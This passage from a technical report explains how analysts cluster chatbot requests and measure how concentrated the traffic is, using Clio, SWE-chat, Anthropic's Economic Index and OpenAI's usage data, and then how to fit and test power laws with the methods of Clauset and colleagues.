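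Another approach is to have a language model write a short label for each request, then group requests with the same label into a cluster. This places no limit on the number of kinds, and a single unusual request can have its own label. But a model may describe the same thing in several ways. It might label three similar requests "debugging Python", "fixing a Python error" and "Python troubleshooting". If nothing else in the sample has those labels, one kind with three requests becomes three *false singletons*.

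Schaeffer and colleagues encountered such synonyms when they had a model label metaphors about time. Time as something that steals was labeled "pickpocket" in one set of answers and "thief" in another. "Weaver" in the first set corresponded to "tapestry" in the second. The researchers knew the labels matched and adjusted for it. Software that compares labels letter by letter would have treated them as different ideas.

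The number of false singletons can be large even if the labels are sensible. Suppose that a cluster contains *c* requests and that the labelling model picks at random among *s* equally likely synonyms for each. A given request ends up alone if all the other *c* − 1 requests get different labels from it, so the expected number of singletons is

*c* × (1 − 1/*s*)<sup>*c* − 1</sup>.

With four synonyms, a cluster of two produces 1.5 singletons on average, and a cluster of three about 1.7. In the invented sample, the 240 clusters of two would add about 360 singletons, and the 112 clusters of three about 189. The number of singletons would rise from 1,200 to about 1,750, not counting any from larger clusters, and this would raise estimates of how often new kinds appear.

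Analysts can reduce the problem by embedding the labels and merging those that lie close together, though this again requires choosing a distance. They can also show the model the existing labels and ask it to invent one only when none fits. The result may then depend on the order in which requests arrive, because early labels influence later ones.

### Fixed lists of categories

A fixed list avoids synonyms because the labeller must choose from categories a researcher wrote beforehand. SWE-chat also used a fixed list, separately from its 20 clusters. The list had seven intentions, such as debugging, testing and understanding existing code, plus "other", and a language model assigned each prompt to one of these categories. Understanding code was the most common named intention, at 18.2% of prompts, but 31.5% went into "other".

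Fixed lists suit comparisons over time because their categories keep the same meaning from month to month. But they cannot detect new kinds of request, and once all eight labels have appeared, the missing mass is zero. A growing "other" category may indicate that users have started asking for something different, but it may equally contain vague messages, since SWE-chat's labelling model saw each prompt without the conversation around it. SWE-chat's own example of an "other" prompt is one that lacks context.

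Annotators can disagree even when the list of categories is short. Two annotators independently chose the same intention for 68 of 90 prompts, or 75.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71. The annotators then resolved their disagreements to make a reference set of 100 prompts, and the best language model matched the reference label for 76% of them. Lists with hundreds of narrow categories probably produce more disagreement, because neighbouring categories are harder to tell apart.

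### Clio

Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, combines summaries, embeddings, k-means and labels written by a language model. It first extracts several attributes, called facets, from each conversation. Software computes simple facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes others, such as the task the user wants done. Clio then embeds one written facet from each conversation and groups the embeddings with k-means. The choice of facet affects which conversations are grouped together. Clustering by task might separate a request to translate a recipe from a request to invent one, while clustering by subject might put both under cooking.

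A language model then reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary. A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio uses k-means and a language model again to group them into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad categories at the top. Analysts explore the hierarchy as a tree or a map and can colour the clusters by other facets, for example to see where Claude refuses most often. Anthropic used these clusters to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

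To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages. They started from broad categories, divided these into narrow ones and produced conversations for each. Clio received only the conversations, formed its own narrow clusters and assigned them to the original broad categories. It reconstructed the distribution with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

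This is good evidence that Clio can estimate the shares of broad categories. It is weak evidence about how Clio handles rare requests, because the score counts only the broad category. If Clio put a lone conversation about repairing harpsichords into a cluster on guitar maintenance, and both belonged under music, the answer would still count as correct. Each artificial conversation was also generated from a category, while real ones may fit none or several.

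Clio protects privacy in four steps, two of which remove whole clusters. First, the model that summarises each conversation must leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters must also omit private information, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains some. Private information includes facts that identify a group as small as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters.

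These rules serve their purpose, but they make the output unsuitable for counting rare kinds of request. A lone unusual request will usually be assigned to a large k-means cluster, under a title that describes its neighbours. If it falls into a small cluster instead, the size rule removes it. The account rule also removes any cluster that comes from one person, however many conversations that person had. The stories about Meredith Lexington in WildChat would fail this rule if nobody else asked for anything similar. Anthropic could count clusters before the deletions, but the total would still be the number chosen in advance for k-means.

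Jung and colleagues drew on Clio's method to build their LMArena hierarchy, but had to correct the hierarchy by hand. When a language model built the upper levels alone, some categories were much more general than others at the same level. They added 10% of the higher categories themselves and moved 13% of the 400 clusters. The final hierarchy has 8 broad categories and 53 intermediate ones.

The table compares the main choices in these studies.

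| Study | Text that it clustered | Method | Clusters | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Prompts | HDBSCAN, minimum 32 | 600 | Noise, share not given |
| BERTopic study | Whole conversations | HDBSCAN | 29 | About 24,000 conversations |
| SWE-chat | Prompts without code | HDBSCAN, minimum 520 | 20 | 52.4% of prompts |
| Jung and colleagues | Topic descriptions | k-means | 400 | Nothing at this step |
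| Tamkin and colleagues | Task descriptions | k-means | Thousands | Small clusters and those with private details |

### The same texts under different methods

The studies in the table also used different samples, so they cannot show how much of the variation in cluster counts comes from the method. A dispute about models' answers provides a cleaner test. In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. For their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They plotted the embedded answers in two dimensions and reported two main clusters, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.

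Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and twelve subjects. In their data, the first two dimensions, which are all such a plot shows, captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the embeddings. Capturing 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. Groups that are far apart in the full space can therefore overlap in the plot.

They also reanalysed 2,150 answers about time, from 43 models, that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They clustered the answers using HDBSCAN, a mixture model and spectral analysis. The mixture model describes the data as overlapping clouds of points, and a statistical score determines the number of clouds. Spectral analysis links each answer to its nearest neighbours and identifies groups with few links between them. Separately, a language model labelled what each answer compares time to, without using embeddings.

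| Method | Number of groups in the same 2,150 answers |
|---|---|
| Spectral analysis | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 15 | 5, with 10.7% noise |
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 44 |
| Labels written by a language model | 144 |

The methods found between 4 and 144 groups, and none found two. The counts differ partly because the methods group answers by different criteria, and a dense region of embeddings need not correspond to one idea. One idea dominates the labels, with 90.2% of the answers comparing time to a river, but the tail is much less stable. One model answered with lists of possible metaphors, and leaving out its 50 answers, about 2% of the total, reduced the number of distinct labels from 144 to 78. A prompt that contains several tasks could inflate a count of requests in the same way.

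One setting can matter as much as the method. The researchers ran HDBSCAN with different minimum cluster sizes on 750 of their own answers for each of the twelve subjects.

| Minimum cluster size | Median number of clusters |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 15.5 |
| 15 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 6 |
| 50 | 4 |

These figures use *m* = 1 for the core distance. With a minimum cluster size of 5, raising *m* to 10 reduced the median number of clusters from 32.5 to 10. Statistical scores do not always identify a single best number of clusters either. On one subset of 650 answers, the mixture model had nearly equally good solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters.

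The texts here are answers to one prompt at a time, and requests from thousands of users may form clearer groups. But researchers also use HDBSCAN to cluster requests, and they have to choose values for the same settings.

### Checking a clustering

An analyst can repeat the procedure with different random seeds, embeddings and resolutions. k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres, and UMAP samples at random while it arranges the texts, so even an identical setup can give different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so ten runs would cost less than $500.

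Comparing two runs requires some care, because the cluster numbers have no fixed meaning. A common method takes every pair of requests and asks whether the two runs agree on putting the pair together or apart. With many clusters, this score is almost always high. Two unrelated partitions into 400 equal clusters would agree on about 99.5% of pairs, simply because nearly every pair is apart in both. A better measure ignores those pairs:

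overlap = pairs together in both runs ÷ pairs together in at least one run.

The four WildChat requests in the first section give a small example. Clio's broad level put the philosophy and graphics-processor questions in one cluster and the two video game questions in two others. Dividing the requests into "video games" and "everything else" also joins the first two, but it joins the video game questions as well. The two partitions agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Their overlap is only one in two, because two pairs are joined by at least one partition and only one of those is joined by both.

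The check also has to test the figure the analyst plans to use. Jung and colleagues ran their pipeline twice at each of six values of *k* and checked whether the same prompts fell into the intermediate categories where model rankings varied most and least. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.71, which supports their conclusions about rankings. This agreement does not show that the 400 narrow clusters kept the same members or that the number of rare clusters was stable. An analyst studying the tail should compare the number of singletons in each run and see which requests remain singletons throughout.

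With a small change, Clio's test with artificial conversations could directly measure how often a clustering pipeline loses rare requests. The analyst would plant a few dozen invented kinds of request in a real sample, some once and some two or three times, and count how many the pipeline recovers as separate clusters.

Repeated clustering runs can make the same mistake, so people also need to judge whether pairs of requests are of the same kind. Without a written definition of "the same kind", each person will group requests at a different level of detail. Judging pairs from within a cluster can show that it is too broad. To find false singletons, which are requests wrongly left in clusters of their own, the analyst can show judges a singleton next to the requests most similar to it and ask whether any match.

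Suppose judges examined 100 of the invented sample's 1,200 singletons and found that 30 matched another request. About 840 of the 1,200 would then be true singletons, with a 95% range of roughly 730 to 950. At least two people should judge each pair, because their rate of disagreement shows how well the definition works. If they often disagree about whether two requests are the same kind, the number of singletons will be uncertain no matter how many requests the analyst collects.

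## How concentrated the traffic is

The simplest measure of concentration is the *top-k share*, the share of traffic in the *k* most common clusters. Anthropic publishes this figure for the ten most common tasks people bring to Claude, and one can calculate a similar figure for ChatGPT from OpenAI's data. But a top-ten share leaves out everything outside the ten largest clusters. Measures that use every cluster can give a different picture of the same traffic, mainly because they weight rare clusters differently.

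### The measures

If a partition has three clusters that hold 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of the traffic, the top-one share is 0.5 and the top-two share is 0.75.

The *Gini coefficient* compares every cluster with every other. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of cluster *i* and *N* is the number of clusters, then

Gini = (sum of |*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>j</sub>| over all ordered pairs) / 2*N*.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the shares are equal and close to 1 when one cluster out of many holds nearly everything. In the example, the large cluster differs from each of the two small ones by 0.25. Counting each pair in both orders gives four differences, which add up to 1. Dividing by twice the number of clusters gives a coefficient of 1/6, or 0.17.

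*Entropy* measures how hard it is to guess which cluster a request belongs to:

entropy = −(sum of *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>).

In this example, the entropy equals the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a request's cluster. Asking whether the request is in the largest cluster is enough half the time, and the other half takes one more question, so the entropy is 1.5. The *effective number* of clusters is the number of equally common clusters that would have the same entropy, here 2<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 2.83.

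Another effective number comes from the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two requests picked at random belong to the same cluster. Here the sum is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. With *k* equally common clusters it would be 1/*k*, so the effective number is 1/0.375 = 2.67.

Both effective numbers are *Hill numbers*, a family of measures that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

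Hill number of order *q* = (sum of *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>*q*</sup>)<sup>1/(1 − *q*)</sup>.

Rare clusters count for less as *q* increases. At *q* = 0 the formula counts all clusters equally and gives 3, and at *q* = 2 it gives 2.67. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but its result approaches the 2.83 from entropy as *q* approaches 1. For very large *q* the result approaches 2, which is 1 divided by the largest share.

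### Which measures respond to the tail

The invented sample of 10,000 requests shows how much these measures differ. Suppose its largest cluster has 500 requests, and a check finds that its 1,200 singletons are really 600 pairs.

| Measure | Effect of merging 1,200 singletons into 600 pairs |
|---|---|
| Number of clusters | Falls by 30%, from 2,000 to 1,400 |
| Effective number by entropy | Falls by 8% |
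| Effective number by sum of squares | Falls by less than 0.5% |
| Top-ten share | No change |

Merging doubles the share of each affected request's cluster, which lowers that request's term in the entropy by one bit. The entropy is the average of these terms, and 12% of requests are affected, so it falls by 0.12 bits. This multiplies the effective number of clusters by 2<sup>−0.12</sup>, or 0.92. The sum of squared shares rises by only 0.000012, while the largest cluster alone contributes 0.0025.

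The correction would barely change the top-ten share or the sum of squares, but it would reduce the number of singletons, on which the novelty estimates depend, from 1,200 to zero.

Entropy is sensitive to the tail, which makes it harder to estimate. An estimate from a sample tends to be too low because it leaves out the clusters that the sample missed. The sum of squares is much less affected because those clusters are usually small and would add little to it.

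The Gini coefficient depends heavily on which clusters the analyst counts. Adding a fourth, almost empty cluster to the small example raises it from 0.17 to about 0.38, although the traffic has barely changed. A coefficient for tasks would depend on whether the analyst included tasks that nobody had asked for. The Gini coefficient works better for comparing a fixed set of places. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) used it to compare Claude use per person across US states, and the coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025.

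### The ten commonest tasks on Claude

For its Economic Index, Anthropic assigns conversations to tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks they involve. It reports separate figures for Claude.ai, its chat website, and for its API, through which software sends requests to Claude. The table combines figures from *Economic primitives* and *Learning curves*, which Anthropic (2026) published two months later.

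| Sample | Top ten tasks on Claude.ai | Top ten tasks on the API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not tracked |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The Claude.ai sample from November 2025 contained over 3,000 different tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. If all tasks had been equally common, ten of them would have made up about 0.3%. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of conversations on Claude.ai and about 10% of API records.

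The other tasks each accounted for only about one in 4,000 Claude.ai conversations on average, but together they made up 76% of the total, so the tail is heavy.

Anthropic identifies the ten most common tasks separately for each edition and platform, so a lower top-ten share doesn't mean that the same ten tasks have all become less common.

### Why the Claude.ai share fell

The fall from 24% to 19% on Claude.ai is too large to be sampling error. In a sample of a million independent conversations, a share of 19% has a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, and the design effect of 129 from the earlier example would raise that only to just under half a point. The one-point rise between August and November could more easily be noise.

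However, even a real fall in the share may not reflect a change in what people want from Claude. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to coding work moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code now accounts for much of the traffic. A programmer who used to paste faulty code into the chat window may now give the same job to Claude Code, which removes those conversations from the Claude.ai sample.

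If coding leaving Claude.ai explained the whole fall from 24% to 19% and nothing else changed, conversations about the top ten tasks equal to at least 6.2% of all November conversations would have had to leave, because (24 − 6.2) / (100 − 6.2) = 19%. That is about as many conversations as the most common task had in total.

Anthropic's published figures don't show whether that much coding left Claude.ai. *Learning curves* reports that the share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai fell by 18% between August and February. It also puts that share at 35% in February, slightly above the 34% that *Economic primitives* gives for November. An 18% fall to 35% would have started from about 43%, but Anthropic had earlier said the share peaked at 40% in March 2025. Anthropic probably used a different counting method for at least one of these figures.

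The top ten tasks' share of API traffic rose only from 32% to 33%, even though a large amount of coding work arrived. Anthropic attributes the small increase to Claude Code dividing a job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. Fixing one bug might involve reading files, editing code and writing a test, and each call could count as a different task.

Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 API records are requests to fix bugs, and that none of the others involve coding. An agent then takes over the bug fixes and makes five calls for each. The classifier labels all five calls as coding, but only one as bug fixing. Coding rises from 10% of the records to 36% (50 of 140), while bug fixing falls from 10% to 7%, even though people asked for the same work.

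This splitting helps explain why the API share stayed nearly flat. It doesn't explain the fall on Claude.ai, where Anthropic points to both the loss of coding and a change in the mix of uses. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Students in some countries were on holiday during the February sample, so part of the change may reverse. More casual users also signed up, and they asked about subjects such as sports, products and home maintenance.

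A more varied group of users can make traffic less concentrated even if each person's requests are as narrow as before. Suppose two equally large groups each devote 20% of their conversations to a favourite task that the other group never asks for. In the combined traffic, each favourite task accounts for 10% of conversations.

Something similar may be happening on Claude.ai. Each group's top ten tasks made up 20.7% of conversations among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users. Both shares are above the 19% for Claude.ai as a whole, as expected if the two groups' most common tasks differ.

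### Broad categories on ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures look much more concentrated, largely because its categories are broader. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarised a September 2025 study, classed three-quarters of conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. OpenAI has since published data up to September 2026. In that month, the same three categories made up 28.1%, 20.2% and 21.4% of messages, or 69.7% together, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

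According to Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, a language model gives each message one of 23 labels, and OpenAI then groups the labels into seven topics. Below are the shares of five topics and the combined share of the other two.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
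| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Other two topics | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The combined share of the three largest topics fell from 76.9% to 69.7%. The effective number of topics, calculated from the sum of squared shares, rose from about 4.2 to between 4.9 and 5.3, depending on how the last row divides between its two topics. ChatGPT use has therefore become more evenly spread over these topics, but this does not show whether requests within each topic have become more varied.

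As with Claude, some of the change may come from people switching products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent technical use. Programmers who moved from ChatGPT to Codex would have reduced the programming share even if they still needed as much help with code.

The new data are also not directly comparable with the 2025 study. Information seeking made up 24% of use in June 2025 according to the study, but 18.3% according to the new data, although Search Engine Journal found that both used the same instructions to classify messages. OpenAI's change from sampling conversations to sampling messages may explain part of the gap, because a quick factual question may be the only message in its conversation.

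The same traffic looks more concentrated when it is divided into broader categories. In November 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 34% of Claude.ai conversations and education for 15%, so two of the 22 occupation groups made up 49%. In the same sample, the ten largest tasks made up only 24%. Bug fixing, at 6%, is one of the tasks in the computer and mathematical group.

Merging whole narrow categories into broad ones can never reduce the top-*k* share, because the *k* largest narrow categories fall into at most *k* broad ones, which hold at least as much traffic. For example, OpenAI's writing topic combines editing, personal writing, translation, summaries and arguments, and fiction. Its 21.4% share could come almost entirely from one of these five labels, or about 4.3% could come from each.

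Some of the published figures for both companies appear below. Anthropic's June 2026 edition sorted conversations by what Claude produced, such as an explanation or a document. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) links ChatGPT use to 165 work activities, which are broader than the tasks in Anthropic's series.

| Traffic | Partition | Largest categories counted | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
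| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Over 3,000 tasks | 10 | 24% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 22 occupation groups | 2 | 49% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, June 2026 edition | Over 30 output types | 3 | 43% |
| ChatGPT work messages, third quarter of 2026 | 165 work activities | 10 | 51.1% |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | 7 topics | 3 | 69.7% |

The 51.1% for work activities is an average over 74 countries, down from 56.0% in early 2025. It excludes messages unrelated to work, which were about two-thirds of ChatGPT's total in September 2026. Comparing it with Claude's 24% is therefore a poor way to judge which company's users make more varied requests. A fair comparison would require sorting both companies' traffic into the same categories and counting the same unit, either messages or conversations.

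### What lies outside the head

A top-ten share of 19% means the other 81% of conversations fall outside the ten most common tasks. It doesn't measure how many of those conversations involve tasks absent from earlier samples.

Almost every task in the February sample from Claude.ai had appeared in an earlier edition, and far fewer tasks were new than in November. The ten most common tasks also made up a smaller share of the sample, so lower concentration did not mean more new tasks.

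## Fitting and testing a power law

A top-ten share reduces the rank-frequency curve to a single number. A power law would describe the whole curve with one exponent, which an analyst could use to estimate how the number of clusters grows with sample size and to make predictions beyond the sample. Researchers have reported power laws for conversation lengths, words and the skills inside a model, but the quality of these fits varies greatly, and none concerns the kinds of request that users send.

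### Ranks and sizes

Zipf's law takes its name from the linguist George Zipf, who reported it for words. For clusters it reads

frequency of the cluster at rank *r* = *C* × *r*<sup>−*s*</sup>,

where *C* is the frequency of the most common cluster. With *s* = 1, the second cluster is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common. A larger *s* makes the curve fall faster.

The same law has a second form, which describes how many clusters there are of each size:

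proportion of clusters with *x* requests ∝ *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>, with *α* = 1 + 1/*s*.

The two are linked because exactly *r* clusters are at least as large as the cluster at rank *r*, including that cluster. If its size is *x* = *C* × *r*<sup>−*s*</sup>, with *C* now the largest cluster's size, then *r* = (*C*/*x*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>. The number of clusters with at least *x* requests therefore falls as *x*<sup>−1/*s*</sup>. The number with about *x* requests is the rate at which that count drops as *x* rises, so it falls as *x*<sup>−(1 + 1/*s*)</sup>.

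If *s* = 1.25 and the largest cluster has 1,000 requests, the tenth largest has about 56 and the hundredth largest about three. The matching size exponent is *α* = 1 + 1/1.25 = 1.8.

As *s* rises from 0.5 to 2, *α* falls from 3 to 1.5. Papers use the letter *α* for both exponents, so reported values of 1.25 and 1.8 may describe the same curve.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Taking logarithms turns Zipf's law into

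log frequency = log *C* − *s* × log *r*,

which is a straight line with slope −*s*. Many researchers therefore plot their data on logarithmic axes, fit a line by least squares and report the slope. They often add *R*², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that such a plot is weak evidence of a power law. They drew 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, a lognormal (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) and an exponential (in which each extra unit of size cuts the probability by the same proportion). All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

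A lognormal does bend, but slowly. If the logarithm of the size has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the slope of the lognormal's density on logarithmic axes is

−1 − (ln *x* − *μ*)/*σ*².

With the values Clauset and colleagues used, *μ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 2, the slope is −1.5 at size 10, −2.1 at size 100 and −2.7 at size 1,000. The slope changes by about 0.6 over each tenfold range, and sampling noise can easily hide a change of that size.

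A high *R*² adds little evidence for a power law. Because the analyst has sorted the clusters from largest to smallest, the curve can only fall, and a falling line will capture most of the variation under almost any distribution. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) had language models do a standard word-listing test and ranked the words they produced by frequency. It reports rank exponents of 1.19 to 1.53 and treats *R*² values of 0.86 to 0.92 as an adequate fit to a power law, but those values don't rule out a lognormal.

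The slope can also be wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with *α* = 2.5 and tried several ways of recovering the exponent.

| Method | Estimate of *α* (true value 2.5) |
|---|---|
| Line through a histogram | 1.5 |
| Line through the cumulative histogram | 2.37 |
| Line through the rank-frequency curve | 2.57 |
| Maximum likelihood for whole numbers | 2.49 |

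The rank-frequency line came fairly close, but its actual error was 0.07, more than ten times its stated standard error of 0.006. The usual error formula assumes that points vary independently, but neighbouring points on a rank-frequency curve do not. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also used random numbers and likewise found that straight-line methods tend to give wrong exponents, while maximum likelihood is more reliable.

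### Choosing the lower cutoff

Few real quantities follow a power law at every size. Clauset and colleagues therefore first choose a lower cutoff, *x*<sub>min</sub>, and fit the power law only to clusters with at least that many requests. If the cutoff is too low, clusters that don't follow the law distort the exponent. If it is too high, the analyst discards useful data.

To choose the cutoff, they try each possible value in turn. For each one they fit the exponent and compute

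*D* = the largest gap between *S*(*x*) and *P*(*x*) for *x* ≥ *x*<sub>min</sub>,

where *S*(*x*) is the proportion of the remaining clusters with at least *x* requests, and *P*(*x*) is the proportion that the fitted law predicts. They keep the cutoff with the smallest *D*. In their tests on artificial data, this gave good results with about 1,000 or more observations above the cutoff. Chiang and colleagues' clustering of Chatbot Arena prompts had only 600 clusters altogether.

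### Fitting the exponent

Maximum likelihood picks the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. For whole-number sizes there is a convenient approximation:

*α* ≈ 1 + *n* / [sum of ln(*x*<sub>i</sub> / (*x*<sub>min</sub> − ½))],

where *n* is the number of clusters at or above the cutoff and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the size of each. The half appears because the formula treats a size of 10 as a rounded value that could lie anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5. The result is accurate to about 1% when the cutoff is at least 6. For lower cutoffs the analyst should solve the exact equation by computer. Leaving out the half can be a serious mistake: in the test with 10,000 whole numbers and a cutoff of 1, it produced an estimate of 4.46 where the true value was 2.5.

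The standard error is roughly (*α* − 1)/√*n*.

Suppose the search settles on a cutoff of 10 for the invented sample of 10,000 requests, and that 144 of its 2,000 clusters are at least that large. The largest, with 500 requests, contributes ln(500/9.5) = 3.96 to the sum. If all 144 logarithms add up to 160, then

*α* = 1 + 144/160 = 1.9, and *s* = 1/0.9 = 1.11.

The standard error of *α* is 0.9/12 = 0.075. The 95% range is about 1.75 to 2.05 for *α*, or 0.95 to 1.33 for *s*.

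This fit excludes 1,856 clusters, including every singleton. If the same law held down to clusters of one, an *α* of 1.9 would imply about 980 singletons, and the ends of the 95% range would imply roughly 600 and 1,600. The sample contains 1,200, which is within that range, but the range is too wide to give a precise estimate. Even when a power law holds for both common and rare clusters, fitting it to the common ones is therefore a poor substitute for counting the rare ones.

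### Testing the fit by simulation

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues test whether a power law is plausible by comparing the real data with artificial data generated from one.

The computer generates many artificial samples of the same size as the real one. It draws values above the cutoff from the fitted power law and redraws values below the cutoff from the real data. It then fits a new power law to each artificial sample and computes *D* for that fit. The *p*-value is the proportion of artificial samples with a larger *D* than the real data. If 600 out of 2,500 have a larger *D*, *p* is 0.24, so chance alone could easily produce a mismatch as large as the real one.

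Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when *p* is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial samples are enough to estimate *p* to within 0.01.

A low *p*-value here counts against the power law, whereas in many experiments it supports the researcher's hypothesis. A high *p*-value is weak support if the sample is small. With 100 or fewer values, the test could not reject a power law even for data from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

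### Comparing rival distributions

A power law can pass this test while another distribution fits just as well. The last step compares them using the log likelihood ratio,

*R* = sum of [ln *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>)],

where *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the power law gives to a cluster of size *x*<sub>i</sub>, and *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability under the rival. A positive *R* favours the power law. Because *R* varies by chance, the analyst divides it by *σ*√*n*, where *σ* is now the standard deviation of the individual differences.

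Suppose that in the invented sample, the power law's log-likelihood exceeds the lognormal's by an average of 0.02 per cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 144 clusters, *R* is 2.88 and *σ*√*n* is 3.6. Their ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.42, so the data don't show which distribution fits better. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, about 610 clusters above the cutoff would be needed to bring *p* below 0.1.

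Another rival is a power law with an exponential cut-off:

proportion of clusters with *x* requests ∝ *x*<sup>−*α*</sup> × e<sup>−*λx*</sup>.

Unlike *x*<sub>min</sub>, this cut-off acts on the largest clusters, making them rarer than a pure power law would. Setting *λ* to zero gives the pure power law, so the version with a cut-off can never fit worse. The analyst therefore needs a slightly different test to decide whether the improvement is more than chance.

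The choice of distribution matters most for predictions. Clauset and colleagues point out that two curves that look the same over the observed range can give very different predictions far outside it. An analyst who only wants to know how much traffic the rare clusters hold can add up their requests without fitting a distribution.

### What survives the tests

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed the simulation test. For the other 17, the lognormal usually fitted about as well as the power law. For almost a dozen of the 24, a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better than the pure law.

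Of the 24 data sets, one day of website visits by America Online's customers is perhaps the closest to chatbot traffic, since both reflect what a large group of people chose to ask a computer for. The data cover 119,724 sites, and the pure power law failed decisively. Calls received by AT&T's telephone customers passed the simulation test with a *p*-value of 0.63, but the likelihood ratio favoured both the lognormal and the power law with a cut-off over the pure power law.

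Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* received the rating "good". That fit used a lower cutoff of seven occurrences, which kept 2,958 of the 18,855 distinct words, and the power law's advantage over the lognormal was not statistically significant. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites later work on large collections of text that found two regimes, with a rank exponent of about 1 for common words and closer to 2 for rare ones. Extending a fit from the common words to the rare ones would therefore overstate how often the rare ones occur.

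### How clustering changes the exponent

The procedure takes the cluster sizes as given, but they depend partly on the clustering method. If every cluster were split into three equal parts, the exponent would stay the same, because every size would fall to a third and every rank would triple, which shifts the curve without changing its slope. The exponent changes when the method treats large and small clusters differently.

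k-means does this because it tends to split large groups and absorb lone requests. Suppose the five most common kinds of request have 1,200, 600, 400, 300 and 240 members, which is Zipf's law with *s* = 1. If k-means divides the largest into three clusters of 400, the sizes become 600, 400, 400, 400, 400, 300 and 240. A line from the largest to the smallest now has a slope of −0.47 instead of −1, although nobody has changed what they ask for. At the other end of the curve, the singletons disappear.

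A minimum cluster size cuts off the tail. With SWE-chat's minimum of 520 prompts, the largest of its 20 clusters is less than eight times the size of the smallest. A line from the largest to the smallest has a slope of −0.69, but a lower minimum would have added smaller clusters and could have given a different slope. Twenty clusters are also too few, since Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations for a reliable exponent and many more to rule out rival distributions.

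In principle, a minimum cluster size doesn't affect the fit if *x*<sub>min</sub> is above it, because the fit ignores clusters smaller than *x*<sub>min</sub>. However, HDBSCAN can also label prompts at the edges of large clusters as noise. If it removes a larger share of prompts from some clusters than from others, it also changes the relative sizes of clusters above the minimum.

Merging and splitting can also bend the curve at one end only. If the analyst put the 2,016 requests from the invented sample's clusters of one, two and three into a single "other" category, that category would rank first, at four times the size of the largest real cluster. Labels that split small clusters into false singletons instead lengthen the tail and leave the common clusters almost unchanged. Either error could make a true power law fail the tests, and a clustering could also make some other distribution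 look like a power law.

### Skills inside a language model

Work on a different question provides direct evidence of this distortion. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why a language model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls as a power of its size. It suggests that models learn separate skills, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If the skill at rank *k* is useful with a probability proportional to *k*<sup>−(*a*+1)</sup>, then the skills a model still lacks after learning the first *n* have a combined probability roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>. The remaining loss therefore falls at that rate as larger models learn more skills.

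For six models from the Pythia family, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. The researchers left out a seventh, larger model, which did not fit the trend. Given that exponent, the theory predicts a slope of about −1.08 for the rank-frequency curve of skills.

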